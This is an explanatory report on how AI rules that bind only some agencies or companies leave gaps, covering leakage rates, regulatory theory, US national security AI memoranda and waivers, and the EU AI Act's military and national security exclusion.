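# Gaps Created When AI Safety Rules Bind Only Some Agencies or Actors

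## How a rule comes to bind some actors and not others

Rules on artificial intelligence, like most rules, bind some organisations but not others that are equally able to do what the rules restrict. A city council can give orders to its own departments but not to a federal agency in the same city. A government can attach conditions to the research it funds while privately funded laboratories carry on as before. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, excludes systems that companies put on the market exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. When a rule has gaps like these, the restricted activity may stop, continue among the actors it doesn't bind, or move to them from the actors it does. If most of the activity moves, the rule can heavily burden those it binds while doing little to reduce the activity overall.

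A few terms help distinguish these outcomes. A *bound actor* is an agency, company or person that must follow a rule. An *unbound actor* can carry out the same activity without having to follow the rule. An *exemption* is a clause that expressly leaves an actor or a use out of a rule. Many unbound actors need no exemption because the rule-maker never had power over them. *Migration* means that a restricted activity moves from bound to unbound actors because of the rule. *Persistence* means that an unbound actor continues what it was already doing. This can be a serious gap in the rule's coverage, even though the rule did not move any activity to that actor.

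### The leakage rate

The *leakage rate* measures migration. When a rule causes an activity to fall among bound actors and rise among unbound actors, the rate is the rise divided by the fall.

In a hypothetical example, a rule restricts how some government agencies use an AI tool. The agencies it binds cut their use by 90 units, and the others increase theirs by 30.

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
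|---|---|---|---|
| Bound agencies | 100 | 10 | −90 |
| Unbound agencies | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| All agencies | 140 | 80 | −60 |

The leakage rate is 30/90, or one third, which is realistic and close to what economists measured in UK banking. The net cut is the fall among bound agencies multiplied by one minus the leakage rate, or 90 × 2/3 = 60 units. Of the 70 units outside the rule after it took effect, 40 are persistence and 30 are leakage. Someone who counted only after the rule took effect might conclude that most of the activity had moved there.

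The before-and-after figures can also be misleading, because use changes for reasons unrelated to the rule. If the unbound agencies would have added 12 units anyway, the rule caused only 18 of the 30 units they added, and the leakage rate drops to one fifth. If instead the bound agencies had already planned to retire 30 of their 90 units, the rule caused a fall of only 60, and the rate rises to one half.

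The rate can exceed one if unbound actors more than replace what the bound ones gave up. It can fall below zero if unbound actors copy the rule and cut back too. The rate counts activity, which may be a poor guide to harm. If the 30 units that moved run with fewer safeguards and each does twice the damage, harm falls by the equivalent of 30 units, even though use falls by 60.

### Why rules have edges

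Most limits on whom a rule binds come from limits on the rule-maker's own legal power. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) counts fifteen federal agencies involved in American food regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets standards for almost all food except meat, poultry and processed egg products, which belong to the Department of Agriculture, so even a strict FDA rule does not apply to sausage. The problem was worse in financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, when five federal agencies each covered a sector and some nonbank financial institutions fell outside all of them.

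Freeman and Rossi, both law professors, offer several explanations for why a legislature would divide power like this, without insisting on any one. Congressional committees want a share of power for the agencies they oversee. In 2009, for instance, the chair of the House Agriculture Committee insisted that the Department of Agriculture, rather than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), should certify farm projects under a proposed climate law. Dividing authority can also make a deal possible. In a model that Freeman and Rossi take from political science, the president, the House and the Senate each want a different mix of strict vehicle emission standards and protection for established carmakers. One existing agency would set standards too strict for all three to accept, and another would protect the carmakers too much. If both agencies have a say, any compromise they reach is likely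 to be one that all three prefer to doing nothing. The model explains why a split can appeal to lawmakers beforehand, but it does not predict that the agencies will in fact compromise.

Some splits in authority are accidental. Congress adds new powers to old ones over decades, and courts read the statutes in ways that nobody planned. These splits are hard to change because committees, agencies and the groups they serve all defend them. Freeman and Rossi doubt that Congress could have merged its more than forty homeland security agencies without the sense of emergency after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

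Secrecy is another reason some actors are exempt. Rules are commonly enforced through public reporting and outside audits, and an intelligence agency will object to both. Lawmakers often respond by exempting the agency and leaving it to separate rules of its own. US federal AI rules do this for national security systems, the government computer systems that federal law sets apart for intelligence, military or classified work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that similar exemptions recur across the twenty jurisdictions it surveys. The separate rules are often unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether an exempt agency is bound by a secret rule or by none.

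Other rules come attached to grants or contracts. They bind whoever takes the grant or signs the contract, usually only for the work it covers, and they don't bind anyone who uses other funds. Freeman and Rossi imagine a way around such a rule inside government. Congress bars one agency but not another from spending on some purpose. The two agencies then decide to "share resources" or "pool expertise", and the work continues with the unbound agency's money.

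Definitions also determine which actors a rule binds. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's obligations depend partly on how much computation was used to train its model. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways to avoid the Act's requirements, cites earlier research that calls this compute threshold a proxy that developers can game. Two models may have similar capabilities even though only one exceeds the threshold.

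### Why nobody acts where many could

The gaps described so far occur where an existing rule stops applying. Other harms go unregulated even though several regulators have the power to address them. William Buzbee, an American environmental law scholar, offered a theory of these harms in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003).

The theory begins with a mismatch between a harm and the bodies that could regulate it. Urban sprawl, for example, spreads across towns, counties, state agencies and federal programmes, and no single body's territory or mandate fits it. Many bodies could each deal with a part, but none has clear first responsibility. A body that moves first must supply all the staff time, fight the affected businesses and take the blame if the policy fails, while much of the benefit goes to people outside its territory, who will not thank it or vote for it. Waiting carries little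 risk, because officials can always say that some other body should have acted. Citizens who want protection do not know whom to petition and spread their effort over many offices, whereas opponents of regulation only need things to stay as they are. The result is inaction, even though each choice is reasonable on its own.

Buzbee named the theory after the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture keep adding animals until the grass is gone. In the regulatory version, the shared resource is the opportunity to regulate, and the problem is underuse rather than overuse.

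U.S. federal AI policy is consistent with Buzbee's account of incentives. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) finds that government documents focus most on risks that match an established regulatory category, such as privacy and system security. Coverage is thin for most social and economic risks that cut across sectors, and the gaps tend to fall where harms are complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. But the study also gives other possible reasons for thin coverage, including a deliberate preference for flexibility, a wish to avoid overlapping rules and limited technical expertise. A count of documents cannot distinguish these reasons from the incentives Buzbee describes.

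### When several authorities share the field

Freeman and Rossi start from a different situation, in which Congress has already given power to more than one agency. They call this "shared regulatory space" rather than "redundancy" because the agencies seldom do exactly the same job. Agencies may have the same function, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in antitrust, or related roles in one larger system, as in food safety. They may have quite different missions and still need each other, like the park managers and border police who work on the same land. Or every agency may have to agree before a project can go ahead, as with a power line that crosses federal land.

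Their remedy is coordination, and they describe three main tools for it besides supervision by the White House. The lightest is a duty to consult. In its weakest form, a statute provides only that an agency "may consult" others, which adds little to what officials could do anyway. Stronger versions limit the agency's discretion. For example, the federal energy regulator must ask other agencies for recommendations before it licenses a hydropower dam, and it can reject a recommendation only by publishing findings that it conflicts with the law. The strongest version requires one agency to get another's consent, which effectively gives the second agency a veto.

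The second tool is the interagency agreement, usually a memorandum of understanding. Agencies like these agreements because they are quick and flexible, but courts generally cannot enforce them, and when Freeman and Rossi wrote, no single database listed them. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate permits for power lines on federal land. Nine agencies signed a memorandum in 2006, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. A new agreement in 2009, with deadlines, lead agencies and a single record, finally set up a joint review.

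Joint policymaking is the most extensive form of coordination between agencies. In 2010 the EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote one rule for greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy in new cars. Carmakers had previously faced two sets of federal standards and a third from California, which agreed to accept compliance with the federal rule as compliance with its own. A joint rule is public, can be challenged in court and is hard to abandon quietly. Joint rules are also rare, making up 139 of the 3,572 federal rules in 2010 (3.9%).

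These tools bear on migration because firms exploit divided authority. Freeman and Rossi define regulatory arbitrage as regulated parties trying to get the best deal from overlapping authorities or to play them against one another. They cite reports that large banks took their complaints about one bank regulator to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve after 2008. Agencies that have publicly committed to the same position are harder to play against one another. But coordination can also help agencies get round a rule, as in Freeman and Rossi's example of the two agencies that pool resources. Whether closer cooperation narrows a gap or helps agencies exploit it depends on what they cooperate on and whether anyone oversees them. Freeman and Rossi conclude that Congress would have to "monitor the monitors".

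### Three dimensions, and the case for fragmentation

*Designing Regulation Across Organizations* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2021) argues that proposals to give one agency all the power confuse separate choices. Authority can be centralized or decentralized, depending on how many bodies hold it and at what level. It can be overlapping, where two bodies have the same task over the same subject, or distinct. The bodies can also coordinate or act independently. Changing one of these dimensions need not change the others. For example, sovereign states have distinct powers and can coordinate by treaty, while units inside one large department can work at cross-purposes. The right choice may also differ by task, so that one body sets standards and several carry out inspections.

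Camacho and Glicksman's main cautionary example is the reform of US intelligence after September 11. The official inquiry found that agencies communicated poorly and withheld information. Camacho and Glicksman read this as a failure of coordination, but Congress responded largely with centralization, creating a new Director of National Intelligence. In their view, the reform did not address that failure and gave up some of the variety in method that intelligence work needs.

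Fragmentation has advantages. Agencies that act independently can compete, which makes groupthink less likely. Local bodies know local conditions, and specialised ones bring different expertise to a shared problem. Overlap provides a safety net if one regulator fails or falls under the influence of the industry it oversees. *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority*, by Camacho and Glicksman in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of California's special permission under the Clean Air Act to set stricter car emission standards than the federal government. Other states may adopt California's standards, and enough did that manufacturers could not ignore the combined market. This is roughly equivalent to a leakage rate below zero, because the stricter rule spread to places it had not bound.

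The safety-net argument is hard to reconcile with Buzbee's view that having many possible regulators helps explain why none acts. Freeman and Rossi also cite a legal scholar, Jason Marisam, who thinks that abdication is the most common result when two agencies receive the same job. The disagreement arises partly because the circumstances differ. In one of Freeman and Rossi's examples, the regulator of offshore drilling neglects safety, but a Coast Guard inspection catches the fault because the Coast Guard has its own reason to be on the rig. With sprawl, no regulator has a reason to act first. Redundancy seems to be a good safeguard when the second agency already has a duty and a budget, but a poor one when that agency can choose whether to act.

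The theories also call for different remedies. Buzbee is concerned with harms and actors that no rule covers. The remedy there is to create an obligation by clearly assigning responsibility to one regulator, granting a new power or widening a rule. Consultation between agencies is not enough, because it gives them no new authority over a company. Freeman and Rossi deal mainly with existing powers that overlap or are divided, as do most of Camacho and Glicksman's examples. In these cases, the agencies can coordinate or lawmakers can divide their powers more clearly. Exemptions need separate treatment because lawmakers left the actor out deliberately. Lawmakers can narrow the exemption, or someone with authority over the exempt actor can impose a matching rule.

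The distinction blurs across national borders, where no legislature can bind everyone. Each state has to extend its own rule, so states must coordinate to reach unbound actors. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from international banking and proposes baseline AI standards with mutual recognition between countries. It calls unanimity unrealistic but suggests that participation by the United States, the EU and one more major jurisdiction would be enough to deter a good deal of arbitrage.

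### What migration requires

A gap in a rule's coverage leads work to shift only if an actor outside the rule has the skill, equipment and legal freedom to do the same work. The shift must also be easy enough to be worthwhile, somebody must have a motive to make it, and detection must be weak, or at least slow.

Economists have written the most about why activity moves outside a rule's reach. Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, points out that a rule which "actually bites" puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside, so business moves outward. A rule that drives no business away may therefore have changed nobody's behaviour. Goodhart and Lastra (2010), in *Border problems*, add that finance has two porous borders, one between regulated and less regulated firms and another between states. Public agencies do not seek profit in the same way,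 but they have missions to carry out, and officials who lose a useful tool may well ask a neighbouring agency to run it for them.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that as obligations grow, companies gain a reason to shift functions across organisational or national boundaries, or to switch to practices that are harder to see. An incentive to move does not establish that anything moved, and neither does the warning by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that "regulatory arbitrage" will send AI development to countries with little oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that warning, partly because China, the supposed refuge, has since July 2023 required security assessments and content reviews before companies deploy generative AI. If that is right, developers who moved there would escape less regulation than the warning assumes.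 Some rules are also meant to make moving pointless. *Red Teaming AI Policy* notes that some scholars read provisions of the EU's AI Act as an attempt to stop developers from escaping it by relocating themselves or their systems.

Telling migration from persistence requires a record of what the unbound actors did before the rule. If they did 40 units then and do 40 now, nothing has migrated. If their activity rose, the next step is to check whether it rose more than among similar actors elsewhere that had no newly bound neighbour. A rise that begins soon after the rule, and is largest where the rule is most restrictive, points towards migration. So does evidence that particular customers, staff, contracts or cases passed from a bound actor to an unbound one. Internal documents can establish why activity moved, but usually not how much. An unbound actor's ability to do the work, or the fact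 that it does the work now, is weak evidence of migration on its own.

These tests are feasible in banking, where firms report their lending whether or not the rule binds them. They are much harder to apply to a secret agency, which publishes no baseline. The best available evidence may be a leaked memo or an official inquiry years later, which is enough to establish that work moved but not to calculate a leakage rate.

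## US federal AI rules and the national security agencies

The US government has one set of AI rules for its ordinary computer systems and another for its national security systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes the first set, and the president and the heads of the defence and intelligence agencies write the second. Both sets have changed since 2024, and in June 2026 the national security systems lost their only detailed public rulebook for AI in general.

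OMB issued an early version of the civilian rules, memorandum M-24-10, in March 2024. A year later, President Trump's OMB director replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). For national security systems, President Biden signed memorandum NSM-25 in October 2024, accompanied by a rulebook, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024). Trump rescinded both NSM-25 and the framework on June 5, 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026).

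Two departments also have relevant rules of their own. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive, 139-08, took effect in September 2026, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026).

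| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Whom or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (2024) | Replaced in April 2025 | Federal agencies | AI in national security systems |
| M-25-21 (2025) | In force | All executive agencies, including independent regulators | AI in national security systems; intelligence agencies (from risk practices and inventories); the Pentagon (from inventories of individual uses); contractor-run defence laboratories |
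| NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | Rescinded in June 2026 | Agencies that use AI in national security systems | AI in all other systems; most research |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | In force | The Pentagon, intelligence agencies and others with a national security role | Agencies with no such role |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, updated 2023) | Update due in September 2026 | The Pentagon | The CIA and every other agency outside the Pentagon |
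| Homeland Security Directive 139-08 (revised 2026) | In force | The Department of Homeland Security | Other departments; anything its chief AI officer waives |

### What counts as a national security system

The legal definition comes from federal information security law, at section 3552(b)(6) of title 44 of the US Code. It covers information systems that an agency uses or operates, and those that a contractor or other organisation runs on its behalf. Such a system is a national security system if its function, operation or use:

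- involves intelligence activities;
- involves code-making or code-breaking related to national security;
- involves command and control of military forces;
- involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon; or
- is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.

A system also qualifies if it is protected at all times by the procedures for classified information. Routine administrative systems, such as those for payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, do not qualify merely because a military or intelligence mission depends on them.

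The definition applies to individual systems, so one agency can have some that meet it and others that don't. The Pentagon's payroll software will normally be an ordinary system, while the software that guides a missile is a national security system. Civilian departments have both kinds too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a cybersecurity order that Trump signed a week after NSPM-11, notes that systems owned by civilian agencies play an important part in many military and intelligence missions. M-25-21 excludes AI only where it forms part of a national security system, so it can cover one use of a model and not another. If Homeland Security ran the same chatbot on a classified network and on its ordinary office network, M-25-21 would apply only to the office version.

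M-25-21 also exempts the Intelligence Community from its minimum risk practices, even on ordinary systems, although Vought encourages its members to follow them. The Intelligence Community consists of eighteen agencies and offices, some of them inside civilian departments, such as the intelligence arms of the FBI and Homeland Security.

| | AI in a national security system | AI in any other system |
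|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency or office | Outside M-25-21 | Covered, but exempt from the minimum risk practices and the inventory |
| Pentagon, apart from its intelligence agencies | Outside M-25-21 | Must follow the minimum risk practices; no inventory of individual uses |
| Other executive agency | Outside M-25-21 | Must follow the practices and publish an inventory |

The statutory definition of "agency" that M-25-21 adopts excludes government-owned laboratories that contractors operate, including those engaged in national defence research. One is Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons. But the memorandum also applies to AI developed or used "on behalf of" a covered agency, so a laboratory's work for its parent department might still fall under the rules.

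Cybersecurity policy defines national security systems more broadly. NSPM-12 and its predecessor, the White House's *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense* (2022), also include other Pentagon and intelligence systems described in a neighbouring section of the law. A Pentagon system can therefore be a national security system for cybersecurity but an ordinary one under M-25-21. NSPM-11 contains no definition of its own. If officials use the broader definition when they write the new AI policy, some Pentagon systems could fall under both that policy and M-25-21, unless OMB excludes them from M-25-21.

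### The matching rule of 2024

For a time, at least on paper, there was little gap between the rules for national security uses of AI and those for other federal uses. The 2024 framework required that either OMB's memorandum M-24-10 (or its successors) or the framework itself govern every federal use of AI. In effect, the president imposed a matching rule on the uses that the memorandum left out.

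The framework began by prohibiting agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. Agencies also could not let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim, or remove humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Some of the bans added little because they covered only conduct that was already unlawful, such as "unlawfully" suppressing free speech.

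Other uses were not prohibited but were classed as "high-impact," such as identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Before using AI for these, an agency had to weigh its benefits against its risks, test it in realistic conditions, train the operators, arrange human oversight and, where practicable, get an evaluation from reviewers who had not built the system. M-25-21 requires much the same of civilian agencies, which must test high-impact AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment with an independent reviewer, monitor the system and train its operators.

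The two rulebooks differed more in who could see what agencies reported. Civilian agencies must post an inventory of their AI uses online every year. Under the framework, national security agencies sent an annual inventory of high-impact uses to the president's national security adviser. The public would have received some information, including the total number of waivers, but no list of uses.

Agencies had 180 days, until late April 2025, to start following the framework's risk practices. Trump rescinded the framework a little over thirteen months later. Because it rested on presidential authority alone, he could end it without a vote in Congress.

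### What NSPM-11 changed

NSPM-11 mainly aims to speed up AI adoption. Trump wrote that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" on military AI, and he told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and give national security staff access to the most advanced commercial models without delay. The memorandum also forbids agencies from using AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies.

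The old rules ended on the day Trump signed. Their replacements were due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. The Pentagon had to update Directive 3000.09 and review it every year afterward. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had to issue a policy for AI in national security systems, with implementation and reporting requirements. A classified annex was due on the same date.

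The order of events was a large part of the problem for critics. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum had no equivalent of the framework's prohibitions and risk practices. That is true of NSPM-11 itself, but the policy it ordered could restore some or all of them. In the meantime, agencies still had to obey the Constitution and existing statutes. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had their own AI principles, which M-25-21 cites as the policies that apply to national security systems.

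How much the new policy restores depends on a loosely worded instruction in NSPM-11 that it "should maximize consistency" with civilian requirements such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". NSPM-11 doesn't set a minimum or explain what would make consistency inappropriate. M-25-21 also exempts intelligence agencies from its own minimum practices, so a policy could follow it fully and still leave those agencies exempt.

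NSPM-12 handles the same problem differently. In cybersecurity, national security systems must meet or exceed the protection level of the civilian standards unless the Committee on National Security Systems provides otherwise, so the civilian standard applies by default. NSPM-11 has no such default for AI, and civilian practices reach national security systems only if officials write them into the new policy. The same memorandum gives the committee four members: the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), the director of national intelligence, the director of the National Security Agency and the director of OMB. Three of the four lead organisations that would have to follow the AI policy.

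### What appeared by December 2026

Searches in early December 2026 found no published update to Directive 3000.09 and no published copy of the new policy for national security systems. Officials may still have met the deadline, because NSPM-11 told them to issue the documents but did not require them to publish them. Until the policy is published, outsiders cannot tell whether the civilian practices now apply to national security systems, a weaker version does, or the policy is late.

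The Pentagon has meanwhile continued its work on autonomous weapons. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, Pentagon guidance set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

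The update to Directive 3000.09 could change which weapons it covers even if its main requirement stays the same. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a review process for certain weapons. Its definitions help determine which systems need that review, so narrower definitions would exempt some weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

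### The Homeland Security waiver

A rule may also allow the agency it binds to waive it. The revised Homeland Security directive keeps an earlier ban on using AI for improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals, but Wilkinson reported that it also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told her that waivers have no expiry date and require neither independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices nor notice to Congress or the public.

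Other federal waivers are narrower. Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer can waive a risk practice for a specific application after a written risk assessment. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Waivers under the 2024 framework could lift the minimum practices but not the prohibitions. They lasted up to a year and could be renewed, and the officer had to report each one to the national security adviser within three days.

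A waiver under the Homeland Security directive must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, which should keep M-25-21 in force for the department's ordinary systems. M-25-21 presumes that social media monitoring and location tracking are high-impact when police use them, so the department would still have to test such a tool and assess its impact, or obtain a waiver on M-25-21's terms. But M-25-21 has no list of banned uses, and the ban on improper mass monitoring is the department's own rule, which one of its officials can now waive.

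Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, called the waiver power "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through" and expects that a capable official could justify almost any waiver. The power matters because the department's immigration enforcement agency, ICE, awarded a $125 million contract in September for services that would let it monitor one million people and look for possible crime or fraud before it happens. ICE told Wilkinson that it would check any AI the contractor uses against the directive. Her report describes no case in which the chief AI officer has used the new power.

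A waiver of this kind exempts an agency from the rules for a particular use. The work stays within the agency, and the same staff keep using the same software.

### The Senate committee's draft

Five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the bill as broadly friendly to autonomous weapons. The bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies but defines the human judgment requirement more precisely than the directive does.

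The draft bill would require that human operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. A new repository would collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed doing.

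If Congress passed these provisions, a defence secretary could no longer loosen the core requirements by rewriting a directive, as was possible under the 2024 framework. The provisions would do less to close the gap between agencies because they target the military, and a CIA-operated armed drone could still fall outside them. The committee's text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than several bills from individual Democratic senators. In late October, Congress was still considering safeguards for autonomous systems, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026).

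### Separate rules or one baseline

The most familiar argument for separate rules is the need for secrecy. M-25-21 relies heavily on public inventories, public summaries of waivers and feedback from the people affected. An intelligence agency that published a list of its AI tools would tell its targets what to avoid. Even NSPM-12, with its strict default, bars any measure that would impede military or intelligence activities and requires protection for intelligence sources and methods.

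Supporters also argue that the military needs to move quickly. NSPM-11 claims that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties, and that American forces cannot wait for slow approvals. It also emphasises the chain of command. Supporters argue that if elected leaders and commanders answer for the use of force, neither a software vendor nor a civilian budget office should be able to disable a tool during an operation. Some support comes from people who do not want fewer rules. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the memorandum partly because it calls for updated military AI policies and more technical staff.

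Civilian rules also fit some national security missions badly. M-25-21 gives people a way to appeal when AI contributes to a decision against them, which makes sense for a benefits claim but not for a foreign spy under surveillance. It also offers little guidance on estimating civilian casualties before an air strike, for which the 2024 framework had a specific rule. Separate rules can be stricter than civilian ones where the stakes are higher.

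The critics mostly accept that some differences are necessary. Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, a response to Biden's 2023 executive order and a draft AI policy for federal agencies, calls for the same baseline across the government, with narrow, public exceptions that are each justified by a specific national security reason. It argues that a "two-tiered approach" will probably produce weaker rules for systems that affect people inside the United States, and points to Homeland Security's secret algorithms for flagging travellers and the FBI's use of face recognition. It also calls for an independent oversight body like the board that Congress set up after September 11 to review counterterrorism programmes.

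Critics consider secrecy itself a danger. Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* that classification and companies' trade secrets can together hide an AI system's data and reasoning from courts and independent auditors, so people outside the agency may never learn that the system made a mistake. He added that excessive classification keeps Congress from seeing where the law has gaps.

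Secrecy is a convincing reason not to publish information about an AI system, but a much weaker reason not to test it, assess its risks or have it independently reviewed, since cleared staff can do all of that in private. The 2024 framework required those steps inside the national security agencies. NSPM-12 shows that the current administration will accept a common baseline for cybersecurity, with exceptions. AI may be a harder case because good cybersecurity protects the agency itself, which gives it its own reasons to comply, whereas many AI safeguards protect other people and can delay the agency's work or deprive it of a useful tool.

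The harder problem is who oversees the exceptions. A common baseline will do little if the agencies can secretly exempt themselves from it, while an independent body with security clearances could make separate rules work well by enforcing them. Outsiders currently cannot see the national security policy or any exceptions to it.

### Has any activity moved?

An agency that wanted to avoid M-25-21 could relabel an ordinary system as a national security system or hand the work to an intelligence office. EPIC, Guariglia and Just Security would all have good reason to publicise such a case, but none of them cites one, whether from an agency inventory, an inspector general's report or an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Just Security does refer to a 2017 inspector general's report, but that report criticised five Homeland Security pilot programmes for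 failing to measure whether social media monitoring worked.

These critics describe existing programmes that continued, rather than work that moved outside the rules. The traveller-screening and face recognition programmes in the Just Security article were already running when OMB's rules were still a draft. According to documents that Wilkinson cites, Homeland Security had been working on the surveillance system behind this year's ICE contract since at least 2020.

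The critics' failure to cite a case is weak evidence that nothing has moved, because a relabelled tool would drop out of the public inventory just as a retired one would. Readers would see activity fall among the bound systems but could not see it rise among the others, so they could not calculate a leakage rate. To tell relabelling from retirement, someone with a security clearance would have to trace individual tools, contracts and staff after they left the inventory.

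There are also reasons to expect less relabelling than the size of the gap suggests. National security status brings its own burdens, including the cybersecurity committee's directives and incident reporting, and M-25-21 gives agencies easier ways to avoid its risk practices. An agency can decide that a tool is not high-impact because its output is not a "principal basis" for decisions, run a small pilot, which is exempt, or grant a waiver. An agency that mainly wanted to avoid the paperwork would probably try these routes first. One that wanted to avoid attention would have more reason to relabel, because agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and of decisions that a use on the presumed high-impact list is not high-impact.

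Moving work between agencies may be getting easier. M-25-21 directs agencies to share their custom AI code and models across the government, and NSPM-11 orders joint exchanges of data and models among the national security agencies. Bowman warned Wilkinson that a Homeland Security office could adopt a model that another office had built and reviewed for a different mission, even though the original privacy analysis might not fit the new use. An exempt office could also adopt a civilian agency's model, though this doesn't show that any has.

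The incentive to move AI work under national security rules has probably grown only recently. While the 2024 framework was in force, a high-impact tool relabelled as a national security system would have faced similar testing. That stopped being certain in June 2026, two months after civilian agencies' deadline for documenting their own risk practices. Any moves since then might not appear until the next annual inventories.

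NSPM-12 may eventually produce better evidence on relabelling. It requires every agency to count its national security systems and its other systems each year, and it sets up a working group to settle how civilian agencies classify them. If a department's national security systems increased soon after the civilian deadline while its other systems declined, auditors would have reason to look for relabelling. However, the counts go to the National Security Agency, and NSPM-12 does not require anyone to publish them. They also cover whole systems rather than uses of AI, so an auditor would still have to find out which AI tools had moved and why.

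## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military and national security uses

The European Union's AI Act also exempts national security, but its exemption depends on what the AI is for, while the American one depends on the type of computer system and partly on which agency runs it. The Act can therefore exempt a private company and, at least in principle, cover an intelligence service.

### What Article 2(3) leaves out

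The exclusion is in Article 2(3), which has three parts. The current text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, shows no changes to them from the July 2026 amendments.

The first part excludes "areas outside the scope of Union law" from the Act and preserves the member states' powers over national security, regardless of the type of entity a state entrusts with the work.

The second part, which matters most in practice, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It does not list policing or public security, so the Act still covers software for investigating burglaries. The words "in so far" mean that the Act can cover a product in one use but not in another.

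The exclusion applies to AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a face recognition system to both an army and a police force therefore has to meet the Act's requirements.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers contractors. Without those words, the Act would bind a company that wrote targeting software for an army, but not an army that wrote the same software itself. Few agencies could rely on an exclusion that narrow. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that national security agencies may lack the money and capacity to develop AI without industry. The phrase also means that an intelligence service using AI to solve ordinary crimes cannot claim the exclusion just because it is an intelligence service.

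The military and national security exclusion covers only "AI systems", whereas the Act's research exclusions also cover "AI models". A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU therefore probably still has duties under the Act for that model, even if an intelligence service builds an excluded system with it.

### How a system comes back under the Act

Under Recital 24 in the Act's preamble, a military or national security system falls within the Act's scope when someone uses it for another purpose, "temporarily or permanently" (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*). Whoever puts it to the new use must make sure that it complies. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties by themselves.

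Suppose a company builds a border-surveillance tool that searches travel records for suspicious patterns. This is realistic, since Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, found that studies for EU institutions listed police analysis of plane traffic for "irregular travelling patterns" as a potential use. Statewatch knew of no police force doing this when it wrote.

| What happens | Is the use inside the Act? | Who must ensure compliance |
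|---|---|---|
| The company sells the tool only to an intelligence service, which looks for foreign spies | No | Nobody |
| The service lends it to border police for three months to find smugglers | Yes | The police |
| The company sells it to both from the start | Yes for the police, no for the service's spy-hunting | The company, and the police for their own use |
| The police buy a compliant tool and lend it to the service to look for spies | No | Nobody, for the service's use |

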